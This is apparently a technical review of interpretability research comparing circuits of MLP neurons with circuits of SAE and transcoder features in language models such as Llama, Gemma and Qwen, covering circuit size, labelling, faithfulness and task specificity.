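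A language model wrote a description of each feature from sample text, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other samples activated the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about the same. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

One explanation they consider is that language is already sparse, since any particular word is rare. A random network may preserve much of this sparsity, and the SAE would then find features that respond to single words. Such features are easy to describe but don't show what the model has learned. Consistent with this, the features of the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens, while those of the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. SAEs for trained models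 also contain many single-token features. Of the 38 SAE features that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda could interpret, 16 seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

This objection is weaker for small models. Heap and colleagues found that random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues found that scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. The early comparisons by Cunningham and colleagues used small models, so they are less vulnerable to the objection than similar results for larger models.

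The experiments that ablate features are even less vulnerable. A random model can't do subject-verb agreement, so it has no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. If ablating a few features removes the behaviour from a trained model, those features carry information that the model uses. Heap and colleagues' result therefore mostly weakens the evidence from readability scores. It is also a reason to run the same control on neurons, since a high score alone doesn't show whether a neuron's description reflects training.

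### The price of a dictionary

Neurons are already part of the model, but learned features require training a dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Marks and colleagues trained each of their Pythia-70M SAEs on about 2 billion tokens, and in the first version of their paper they named this training as the main obstacle to applying their method to larger models. By the time they published the work, they could use free SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Covering that model's 26 layers takes 78 SAEs with 16,384 features each, or about 1.3 million features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports that the method still has significant scaling problems.

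Marks and colleagues point out that a dictionary needs to be trained only once, and many people can use the public ones. This argument works well for a popular model that doesn't change. It is weaker for someone who wants to follow a circuit through training or compare a model before and after fine-tuning, because each version may need new dictionaries, and differences between dictionaries could be mistaken for differences between models.

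People find learned features easier to read than the units they have been compared with, and ablating features changes behaviour in the expected ways. But there is little reason to believe the original argument, that a dictionary contains the model's real units, which is what made features seem necessary. If features are only a more readable description, it makes sense to start with neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and to train a dictionary when the neurons prove too hard to describe.

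## Are circuits of neurons larger than circuits of learned features?

Much of the case for circuits of learned features rested on their small size. In Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues needed about 500 SAE features to do what took about 50,000 neurons, but they counted coordinates of the residual stream and of layer outputs as neurons. Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) repeated the comparison with MLP neurons and found that, for subject-verb agreement, neuron circuits were about as small as feature circuits.

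### Two changes to the comparison

They used each neuron's activation inside the MLP, before the layer projects it back to the residual stream. They also scored units with RelP instead of integrated gradients. RelP holds the nonlinear steps constant.

Measuring an MLP's neurons instead of its output can make a circuit much smaller, because a single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B writes to all 4,096 coordinates of its layer's output. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 0.5, and this effect is spread evenly over the coordinates. A search over neurons needs only one unit to capture the whole effect. In a search over output coordinates, each coordinate accounts for only about 0.0001, so capturing half the effect takes 2,048 units. Real effects are less evenly spread, but they should still be diluted to some degree.

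Arora and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the four agreement tasks. For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by score, kept the top k, set the rest to their average activation, and measured faithfulness and completeness for many values of k. The learned features came from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs. Each SAE has 32,768 features, eight for every coordinate of the vector it reconstructs.

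With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also slightly improved the circuits of MLP output features, but not those of residual stream features.

Marks and colleagues also found a factor of about 100 between features and coordinates in Gemma-2-2B, so their choice of baseline could account for nearly all of the advantage they reported for features in that model.

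The comparison also favours SAEs in one respect, because the feature circuits may again include error terms. If a neuron circuit is as small as a feature circuit, that is therefore a slightly better result for neurons than it looks. But the agreement experiments don't include transcoders, which are a closer substitute for an MLP layer than SAEs are.

A circuit of MLP neurons also contains no attention heads, so the heads keep running while the researchers ablate the other neurons. The 200 neurons therefore don't explain how the subject's number reaches the verb.

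It is also not entirely clear how Arora and colleagues ablated the other units. The main text describes mean ablation, but an appendix implies that the agreement experiments used counterfactual values. Counterfactual ablation tends to make good scores easier to reach, so 200 could be an underestimate. The comparison between neurons and features would probably still hold, since both would have the same advantage.

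### Without paired prompts, and in Gemma 2

Most behaviours have no matching set of counterfactual prompts, so Arora and colleagues repeated the search using only the original prompts. They multiplied the slope by a neuron's activation instead of by the change in its activation between two prompts.

Scoring neurons without paired prompts makes it harder to isolate the ones that matter. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on both "The parents" and "The parent", and the slope is 0.1. With paired prompts its score is 0, because its activation doesn't change between them. Without pairs its score is 0.3, although the neuron carries no information about the subject's number.

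Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the coordinates did, and RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The results also held with ablated units set to zero. But the researchers still measured success as the difference between the two verbs' logits, so the test only partly imitates a behaviour whose alternative answer is unknown.

They also tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer and, for the smaller model, a second set with about 65,000. Neuron circuits were again roughly 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Wider SAEs did not give noticeably smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues describe neurons in these models as approaching or competitive with SAE features, a weaker result than the near-tie in Llama.

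A search over neurons also has more chances to pick irrelevant units. One set of residual stream SAEs for Gemma-2-2B has 425,984 features, more than the model's 239,616 neurons, but most features are inactive on any given prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that only about 10,700 to 31,100 features have a nonzero score per example. Nearly every neuron is at least slightly active, so a neuron search must rank perhaps 8 to 22 times as many candidates with nonzero scores.

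### How many edges does the circuit need?

A list of 200 neurons doesn't show which neurons influence which. Arora and colleagues searched for edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges, which they describe as 10% of the candidates, to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

The two figures for the circuit's size, 100,000 edges and 10% of the candidates, don't agree. Arora and colleagues put the number of candidates at up to 500,000, and 100,000 is 20% of that. The true share would be higher, because neurons in the same layer can't influence each other and no token can influence an earlier one. If 10% is right, the circuit has at most 50,000 edges. If 100,000 is right, the 10% may come from counting each pair of neurons in both directions, which gives a million candidates.

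A circuit with 50,000 or 100,000 edges is far too large for anyone to read. The first must contain at least 317 neurons and the second at least 448, while 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 edges among them. If the two experiments are comparable, the 200 neurons with all their connections already form a faithful circuit with fewer than 20,000 edges. The larger edge counts would then result from a poor ranking of edges, and agreement would not require that many. The experiments may not be fully comparable, because Arora and colleagues give the edge formulas for unpaired prompts.

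### From Dallas to Austin

A test of a harder behaviour used a question that researchers at Anthropic had already studied in Claude Haiku 3.5: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The Anthropic team had found features for each step using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron had an automatic description, the best of 20 written by a language model. They picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital" and "state" with six neurons each, "say a capital" with four, "say Austin" with three, and "Dallas" and "Texas" with two each.

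To test these labels, they steered the model by multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, then looked at its most probable next token. Steering changed the top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

They then took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group and steered it alone on 50 such questions, with multipliers from 0 to 2. On most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the model had already identified the state and needed this neuron to go on to the capital. The result doesn't show that the neuron encodes which capital belongs to which state, because a neuron that promotes capitals in general would have the same effect.

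The steering results are good evidence that the labels describe real effects, since steering had the effects expected from the labels. They are weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable. The 23 neurons are 9% of the 257, and Arora and colleagues chose them because their descriptions made sense. The researchers also already knew which steps the Anthropic team had found, so the two sets of groups match partly because of how the neurons were chosen.

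Even the chosen descriptions fit the neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Both could still contribute to the answer in the expected way, but nobody would have labelled them "Dallas" or "say Austin" without knowing the question.

Arora and colleagues also removed by hand 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons gave no information about any particular task. Removing them is a reasonable way to simplify an explanation, and Marks and colleagues similarly left out some Gemma features that they could not interpret. But a neuron that is active on every task can still be necessary for a particular one. Arora and colleagues tested the Texas circuit by steering and did not measure its faithfulness or completeness, so it is unclear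 how much of the model's answer the circuit accounts for, with or without the 12 neurons.

### Can people read the neurons?

The agreement circuits provide a less selective test, because Arora and colleagues list the top neurons from a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" without filtering them. The neurons' positions make sense. At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and seem to encode the noun's grammatical number. At "cars", just before the verb, they are mostly in the last few layers and encode the verb's number.

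The automatic descriptions are much less helpful. The description of the highest-scoring neuron at "secretaries" mentions references to objects or concepts, but when Arora and colleagues read the sample texts, they found that the neuron's negative side responds to plural English subjects, such as "they". Another neuron's description mentions qualities or categories, but the neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. Other descriptions in the same list mention the word "Times" and chemical production. The researchers wrote their own analyses for five neurons.

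Addition shows the same problem more clearly. The researchers traced the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that contribute only when the answer ends in a particular digit. For each neuron and digit, they measured the probability that a random sum ending in that digit gives the neuron a higher score than a random sum that doesn't. A value of 0.5 means the score doesn't help predict whether the answer ends in that digit, while values near 0 or 1 mean it predicts this very well.

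Each of the ten digits had a neuron with a value of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best neuron for the digit 1 reached 0.999, but its description is about the word "and" in lists, not arithmetic. A neuron for the digit 7, with a value of 0.99, has a description about years such as 2017 and US presidents. This description contains a clue to the neuron's arithmetic role, but an analyst would probably notice it only after seeing the arithmetic result.

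It is easier to find a small circuit of these neurons than to describe what the neurons do. Arora and colleagues accept this, and say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Agreement is also an easy case for small circuits, because the task has one rule and two possible answers, and the test sentences follow the same pattern as those used for the search.

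### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026), by the same team, proposes a way to group and describe neurons automatically. Ordinary descriptions use only the text around a neuron's strongest activations. But when the team sampled 128 neurons per layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended on text further back.

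ADAG therefore gives each neuron two lists of numbers for every prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each of the likely next tokens. ADAG measures the similarity of two neurons on each list, replaces negative similarities with zero, and combines the results:

similarity = 2AB / (A + B)

Here A is the similarity of the inputs and B the similarity of the outputs. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, so A is 0.9, but push the answer in opposite directions, so B is −0.8. ADAG sets B to 0, so the combined similarity is 0 and the neurons stay separate. A simple average would be 0.05. If B were 0.3, ADAG's combined similarity would be 0.45.

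A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, with the number of groups chosen by the researcher. With 64 groups on the capitals questions, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10% of pairs under k-means, a standard method.

Language models write several descriptions of each group, and the method keeps the one that does best on a simulation score like OpenAI's. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups from the Texas circuit. For inputs, the average scores were 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, they were 0.81 and 0.65. But the language model's score was the best of 20 attempts, and a language model did the scoring, so the comparison doesn't show that people would find the model-written descriptions better.

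### Do the labels predict what happens?

On the Dallas question, the model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, with 93.4%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both effects fit the labels, but only one of the 25 groups in this circuit changed the top answer when set to zero, and most changed the probabilities very little.

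On a similar question, whose answer is "Atlanta", the model put "Georgia" first for almost every group the researchers ablated. But when they ablated a group labelled "state name bias", "Atlanta" came first with 43.6%.

The labels are unstable. Arora and colleagues print two sets of labels for the same 64 groups, and one group is labeled "western state capitals" in one set and "Montana capitals" in the other. Another is labeled "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other. The sets probably come from separate runs of the language model that shortens the descriptions. Either label may be a fair summary, but the two would lead an analyst to expect different behavior from the group on a question about Wyoming or Cleveland.

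ADAG's most practical test uses a prompt that sometimes gets harmful medical advice from Llama. A hurried user has five pills left over and doesn't know which to take, and the model may recommend taking all of them. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons from variants of this prompt into 20 groups, then zeroed or doubled each group's activations. They generated 50 answers each time and had another model judge them. Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful.

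| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Removing the "pills safety redirect" group made harmful answers three times as common, which is consistent with its label. The next group responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint and shows how an apparently irrelevant word can affect safety.

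But removing two of the groups had the opposite effect from what their labels suggested. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Setting the "pills safety redirect" group to zero also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% without steering to 21%. So ADAG found groups of neurons that strongly influence the behaviour, but its labels did not reliably indicate the direction of that influence.

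In the addition experiment, ADAG sorted the neurons into 256 groups. Some had clear roles, such as responding to even sums or to sums near 42. Yet on 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer. Many groups probably support the same answer, so testing them one at a time underestimates their combined effect. An explanation of how the model computes the sum would have to cover several groups.

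### Results from other researchers

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) provide a partial check in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They used ADAG's code to trace neurons in Gemma-2-2B on 100 questions about capitals, half involving US states and half other countries, and compared the resulting circuits with circuits of transcoder features. They are at Stanford, like some of the ADAG team, but used their own procedure to group and describe the units.

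The language model GPT-5 mini read the descriptions and grouped units with related roles, leaving out those that seemed irrelevant. For each question, it grouped an average of 32 of 148 neurons (22%) and 27 of 45 transcoder features (60%). The numbers grouped were similar, but it left out many more neurons than features.

Neuron circuits may not need to be three times as large. Patel and colleagues kept at most 150 neurons per question, and nearly every circuit reached that limit, so the average of 148 mostly reflects their choice. The comparison still suggests that an analyst using neurons would have more unexplained units. Some of those may have a clear role that the descriptions missed, as the digit neurons in Llama did.

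Using learned features did not solve the problem of descriptions either. On about 200 addition prompts, Patel and colleagues' procedure produced 1,885 groups of transcoder features, but only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most of the names referred to the digits in the prompt. On a sample of these prompts, a language model still picked out a member of the right group from ten candidates 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The descriptions were therefore good enough to tell the groups apart, but they did not explain how the model adds.

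Circuits of neurons can be much smaller and easier to read in a model trained for that purpose. *Sparse Transformer* describes a circuit that predicts "eat" after a story about a hungry character looking for something. Some of its neurons respond to single words such as "something", some respond to the character's hunger, and some directly promote "eat". Setting a hunger neuron to −5 times its activation made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. On further prompts, the circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.95 had a median of 12 neurons.

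Each of these circuits explains one prompt in a model built to be sparse, so they don't confirm the figure of 200 neurons for agreement in Llama. Patel and colleagues did not repeat the agreement experiment. The evidence that circuits of neurons and SAE features are about the same size in Llama therefore comes mainly from the original team, though their results in Gemma point the same way.

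## What do learned features add to the neurons?

Arora and colleagues' agreement experiments compared neurons with SAE features but not with transcoder features, which are a stronger baseline. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both kinds of dictionary on the same model and data and found the transcoder features significantly easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* compared the two in a model whose real units were known because it had been built to be sparse. The researchers gave each dictionary exactly as many entries as the layer had units, then measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between each unit's output direction and the best-matching entry. The average was between 0.365 and 0.469 for SAEs and at least 1.5 times as high for transcoders. Even the transcoders did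 not recover the units exactly, and one configuration reached only 0.661.

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the neurons of ordinary language models. They noticed that a circuit of transcoder features and a circuit of neurons for the same prompt often contained matching nodes, with similar activating text, effects on the output and connections.

### An MLP as a narrow transcoder

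To make the comparison fair, Shabalin and Piotrowski first turned each MLP into something like a dictionary by counting each gated neuron as two units, or poles, one for each sign of its activation. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common. The inputs that caused them lay roughly along W_up + W_gate for the positive pole and W_up − W_gate for the negative pole, as the algebra of gated neurons predicts. Each W here is the neuron's own row of that matrix.

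Each pole thus reads from one direction and writes to one direction, like a transcoder feature. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 poles.

The other step is to make the activations sparse. At every token, Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the k strongest activations, with k between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. The MLP's own output matrix then adds up the contributions of the remaining activations. The result works like a transcoder with 20,480 features, far fewer than the 262,144 in many public transcoders for this model.

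### Why two measures rank them differently

Researchers can judge a substitute for an MLP by how well it reproduces the layer's output y, or by how well the whole model predicts text with the substitute in place. The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here ŷ is the substitute's output and ȳ is the average output. An FVU of 0 means the substitute's output matches the original exactly, and always outputting the average gives an FVU of 1. Prediction is measured by the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of a model whose MLPs are replaced by transcoders. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 article, calls this a replacement model.

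According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, that article found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures. They got the same result in Gemma 3 4B with uncorrected neurons, whose FVU was above 1. They suspect the cause is the extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. To compensate, they trained one linear map per layer, a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix that multiplies the pruned output. With this correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but still a much higher FVU, and this pattern held across models.

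The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of an MLP's output equally. A dictionary can lose the part they use despite a small reconstruction error, or keep it despite a large one. Suppose the output varies along two perpendicular directions, with variances of 6 and 4, and later layers use only the second. A substitute that reproduces only the second direction has an FVU of 0.6 but leaves the predictions unchanged.

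Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. Their transcoder training experiments give this some support. Two methods of tying features more closely to neurons raised the fraction of variance unexplained from 0.195 to 0.209 and 0.221, but lowered the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16 and 1.15. A third method made both worse.

However, the linear map had an advantage in this comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained it partly on the KL divergence itself and report no matching adjustment for the transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the MLP's output. The map also changes the direction in which every neuron writes, so the corrected units are not quite the model's own. The transcoders in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, did better than neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token on a score for how completely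 a circuit's nodes account for the output, but the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained did not.

### Copies of single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it reads and writes in nearly the same directions as one neuron pole. With e and d for the feature's reading and writing directions, both similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.7:

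cos(e, W_up ± W_gate) > 0.7 and cos(d, ±W_down) > 0.7

Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so matches like this can't be chance. But a similarity of 0.7 still leaves about half of the feature's squared length in other directions.

The test covered 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives the share of neuron features in the whole dictionary and among the features active on ordinary text, averaged separately over the first and second halves of each model's layers.

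| Transcoder for | Dictionary, first half | Dictionary, second half | Active features, first half | Active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.1% | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5% | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

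Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In the second half of the layers, they made up more than half of the active features in seven of the 13 transcoders and 14% in the lowest. Much higher figures, such as 82.8% for Gemma 3 27B, come from a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model and a looser threshold of 0.6.

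Circuits also contain many neuron features. In the last third of the layers, they made up about 40% or more of the nodes in every transcoder's circuits except one, where they made up 38%. In the first third of the layers, they never made up more than a third of the nodes.

A neuron feature still differs from its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron was among the 32 strongest neurons. The transcoder therefore applies a stricter cut-off, which may remove some of the weaker activations that make neurons hard to label.

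### How faithful are the other features?

A transcoder can produce the right output by the wrong computation. An article in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, studies this with a model that computes the absolute value of x using two ReLU neurons. Suppose a transcoder for that model has a unit that computes 2 · ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2 it outputs the correct value, 2, but at x = 3 it outputs 4 instead of 3, because its slope is 2 and the true slope is 1.

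For a whole layer, the slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features, with one term d eᵀ for each. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other features alone. In late layers, the same number of the MLP's own strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

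This is good evidence that the other features contribute little to the transcoder's match with the MLP's local behaviour. But the test favours copies of neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms from individual neurons. Like the FVU, the test counts all output directions equally, whether or not later layers use them. It also describes only tiny changes to the input, while an ablation makes a large one.

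Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one with similar reading and writing directions. With 32,000 features per transcoder, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, which is close to the number of neuron poles in the layer. Slightly under half of those were neuron features.

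These were TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features per token. Most of the 13 public transcoders are JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own learned threshold. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred, and at most 13,000 of those could have been neuron features. So at least 80% of the recurring features were something else, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. This is a serious exception to their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

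A third test, which measures how far features' reading directions move from their random starting values during training, also depends on the type of transcoder. In a TopK transcoder, the reading directions of neuron features turned almost completely away from where they started. The other features stayed much closer, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting direction. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that still fired had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

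A feature whose direction barely changes during training keeps an arbitrary starting direction, which would explain why so many TopK features differ between runs. For the same reason, a feature can resemble a neuron only because it started there. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the reading directions of transcoder features to those of neurons, the share of features that ended with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Their other transcoders started from random directions, so the resemblance to neurons in those must have come from training.

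A poor match to neurons doesn't prove that a feature is wrong, because even a network with the right form can fail to recover the original neurons. A gated MLP trained to imitate another of exactly the same size left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained but matched 72.6% of the original neurons. A network a quarter as wide matched 6.3% of them.

### Are the neurons as easy to read?

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sort test to compare how readable the units are. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 received ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then matched a further passage to one of the two units. Neuron poles did about as well as transcoder features when the test used each unit's strongest passages. Neurons did noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations.

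The gap is consistent with the concern that audits of top-activating text miss the meanings that activate a neuron more weakly. The test also penalizes polysemantic units fairly little. If five of a neuron's ten passages contain chemical formulas and five contain plural subjects, the judge can still match a new formula to the neuron. Matching is harder for weak activations because they may involve more meanings than ten passages can cover.

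Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had already scored neurons as if they were a dictionary, without splitting them by sign. They used SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, and kept the ten strongest neurons at each token in one version. These are their results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Random MLP |
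|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from a description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few units | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

The ten strongest neurons score almost as well as the dictionaries on descriptions, but they account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. The tests are also weak. In the description test, a language model labels 14 passages as activating the unit or not, and exactly two of them do. A judge that always answered "not" would score 0.86, more than any method in the table. The ten strongest neurons detect known concepts less accurately than a random MLP, which also has almost no absorption.

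One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The rater found that 8 neurons, 9 SAE features and 11 transcoder features responded to a broader concept. Another 16 transcoder features and 6 neurons had a clear superficial pattern, such as responding to one particular word. In total, the rater could interpret 27 of the 50 transcoder features and 14 of the 50 neurons. Ye and colleagues emphasise the similar number of concepts, but having nearly twice as many interpretable units is an advantage for someone labelling a circuit, if this one rater's judgement is reliable.

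### Word pairs

Transcoders have their clearest advantage in detecting specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and looked in the first six layers for the unit that best separated passages with the pair from passages with only one of its words. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated this unit most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs when the unit was a Gemma Scope feature and for none when it was a neuron.

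The size of this advantage depends heavily on the transcoder's training method. For Qwen 3 4B, neurons matched 0.6% of pairs, a plain TopK transcoder matched 2.6%, and a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes matched 21.7%.

Neurons carry the information, but only in combination. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using one neuron ranked a passage with the pair above one without it 89% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier using one transcoder feature. A classifier using eight neurons also reached 99%. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers represent phrases through combinations of neurons.

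Single neurons did better than single transcoder features in all nine comparisons on a broader set of 113 classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment, code and factual recall. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons were ahead on 79 tasks and the transcoder on 15, with 19 ties. But Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that a unit can separate passages well without representing the concept, as their results for word pairs show.

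### The colour red

Transcoders can also combine neurons into a cleaner unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active, and none of them responded only to red. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to many colours and the word "color", and the third to similar-sounding pieces of words such as "ted", "teddy" and "red".

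One of their TopK transcoders had a feature whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". Its writing direction was close to a weighted sum of four neurons, with the largest weights on the "red" and "transparent" neuron (0.68) and the colour neuron (0.38). The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the largest neuron alone. The combination makes sense because a word that activates both neurons probably names the colour red.

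In the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer, the circuit contained only neuron features, and one of them still mixed "red" with "transparent". So whether an analyst finds a unit for "red" alone depends on which dictionary they use.

Researchers may also be able to separate a neuron's meanings without a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons and grouped each one's strong activations into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active at the same time. A language model could tell two of a neuron's clusters apart 93.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for groups defined by transcoder features. For Gemma Scope the figures were 79.3% and 87.0%, depending on the transcoder. The test covers one layer, but it suggests that much of what transcoders add for a polysemantic neuron is visible in the activity of other neurons.

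### Which models the results cover

Most of the evidence comes from English text, transcoders that replace one layer at a time, and dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski used only automated tests to score interpretability and studied only strong activations on single tokens. They leave open whether their results extend to cross-layer transcoders, which the Anthropic team used for the Dallas question. In two small examples, the features that wrote most to later layers matched neurons least.

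Shabalin and Piotrowski did preliminary work on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers have many more neurons than those of dense models. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder. A transcoder they trained on this layer matched 25.6% of its neurons. In another mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons matched 20.1% of the word pairs, close to the better Qwen 3 4B transcoder and far above the neurons of the dense models. They therefore advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

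## Do the same neurons do the same job on other prompts and tasks?

A label on a neuron is useful only if it holds beyond the prompts that produced the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this by measuring two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same units matter on most examples of a task, and specific if those units matter more for that task than for others. Faithfulness and completeness measure neither, because researchers compute them on one task and average over its prompts.

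A polysemantic neuron can matter consistently for one task without being specific to it. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas, and ablating it lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points on agreement questions and 28 points on chemistry questions. The neuron belongs in the agreement circuit, but it matters almost as much for chemistry.

A unit with low specificity isn't necessarily polysemantic. One label can describe a unit that copies whatever it attends to, even though such a unit helps on many tasks, as Merullo and colleagues found for attention heads. A narrow unit, by contrast, may matter on only some prompts within a single task. A neuron that responds only to words for family members would be in the agreement circuit for "The parents" but not for "The secretaries".

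### Broad units and narrow units

The researchers used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard versions of a science exam. The five models had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, the researchers scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

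They measured consistency by how much of each example circuit lies inside the task's circuit:

reuse = average of (units in both circuits) / (units in the example circuit)

For specificity, they set one task's circuit to zero at a time and measured the accuracy on 200 new examples:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost from ablating another task's circuit)

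If the agreement circuit and the chemistry circuit both consisted of the neuron above, each task would have a gap of zero.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

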